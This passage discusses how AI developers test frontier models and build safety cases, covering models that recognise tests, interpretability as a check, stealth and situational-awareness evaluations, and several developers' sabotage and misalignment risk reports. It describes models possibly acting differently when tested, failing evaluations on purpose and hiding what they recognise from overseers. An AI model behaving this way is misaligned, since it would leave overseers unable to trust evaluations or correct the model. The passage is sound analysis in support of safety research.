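OpenAI's replayed coding jobs are the best evidence for this view, since a judging model could barely distinguish them from the originals. Automation is also making other test environments cheaper to build. When tests aren't realistic enough, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help. If researchers could reliably detect that a model had recognised a test, they would know which results to discard.

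Cohen replies that tricking an agent works until an agent sees through the trick. Hundreds of papers could show that a method works on every system so far, but their results would not apply to the first system that recognised it was being tested. Interpretability could fail in the same way if a model's internal states became harder to read as it became more capable.

But overseers can get some warning that models are learning to recognise tests. Evaluators already measure how well each new model distinguishes tests from real use, and the scores have risen over several generations. An overseer could decide in advance to stop relying on a kind of test once models recognise it too often. This works only if models don't hide what they recognise, so this position depends heavily on evidence from inside the model.

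### What developers claim from their tests

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context, so a safety case for using AI to prepare simple tax returns would not cover using it to manage a client's investments. AI developers have not yet matched the safety cases of older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

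To deceive its developers successfully, a model has to understand its situation and get around their oversight. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests both abilities and argues that a model that fails very likely can't scheme successfully in deployment. The developer then doesn't need to test whether the model would scheme if it could, which is difficult. But the argument assumes that the model didn't fail on purpose, and it no longer applies once a model passes.

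Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes broader claims about conduct. It examines several ways in which the model could cause harm. According to METR (2026), which reviewed the report, it assesses the safeguards against each of these and adds four general claims that apply to all of them. One is that a model trained by Anthropic's standard methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own. Another is that Anthropic's assessment, which drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing, found no such goals. Anthropic also claims that the model couldn't have undermined this assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

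Tests are thus one of several sources of evidence, but the conclusion also covers tasks that nobody could test realistically. The argument from unreliability resembles Google DeepMind's, and both get weaker as models get better at complex work.

Anthropic's confidence has fallen as its models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from misaligned autonomous actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) still rated the risk very low, but higher than for earlier models. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

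By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing what models had done in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's own incidents occurred when misconfigured tests reached real organisations, so its rating changed partly because of harm the tests caused by accident.

Anthropic relies heavily on evidence other than tests when it assesses the risk from automated AI research. METR notes that this part of the February 2026 risk report drew on internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used the models, as well as on private sets of research tasks. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. By August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), models nearly always passed the company's best task-based tests of this ability, so the tests could no longer show what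 the models were unable to do. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but this made it less confident.
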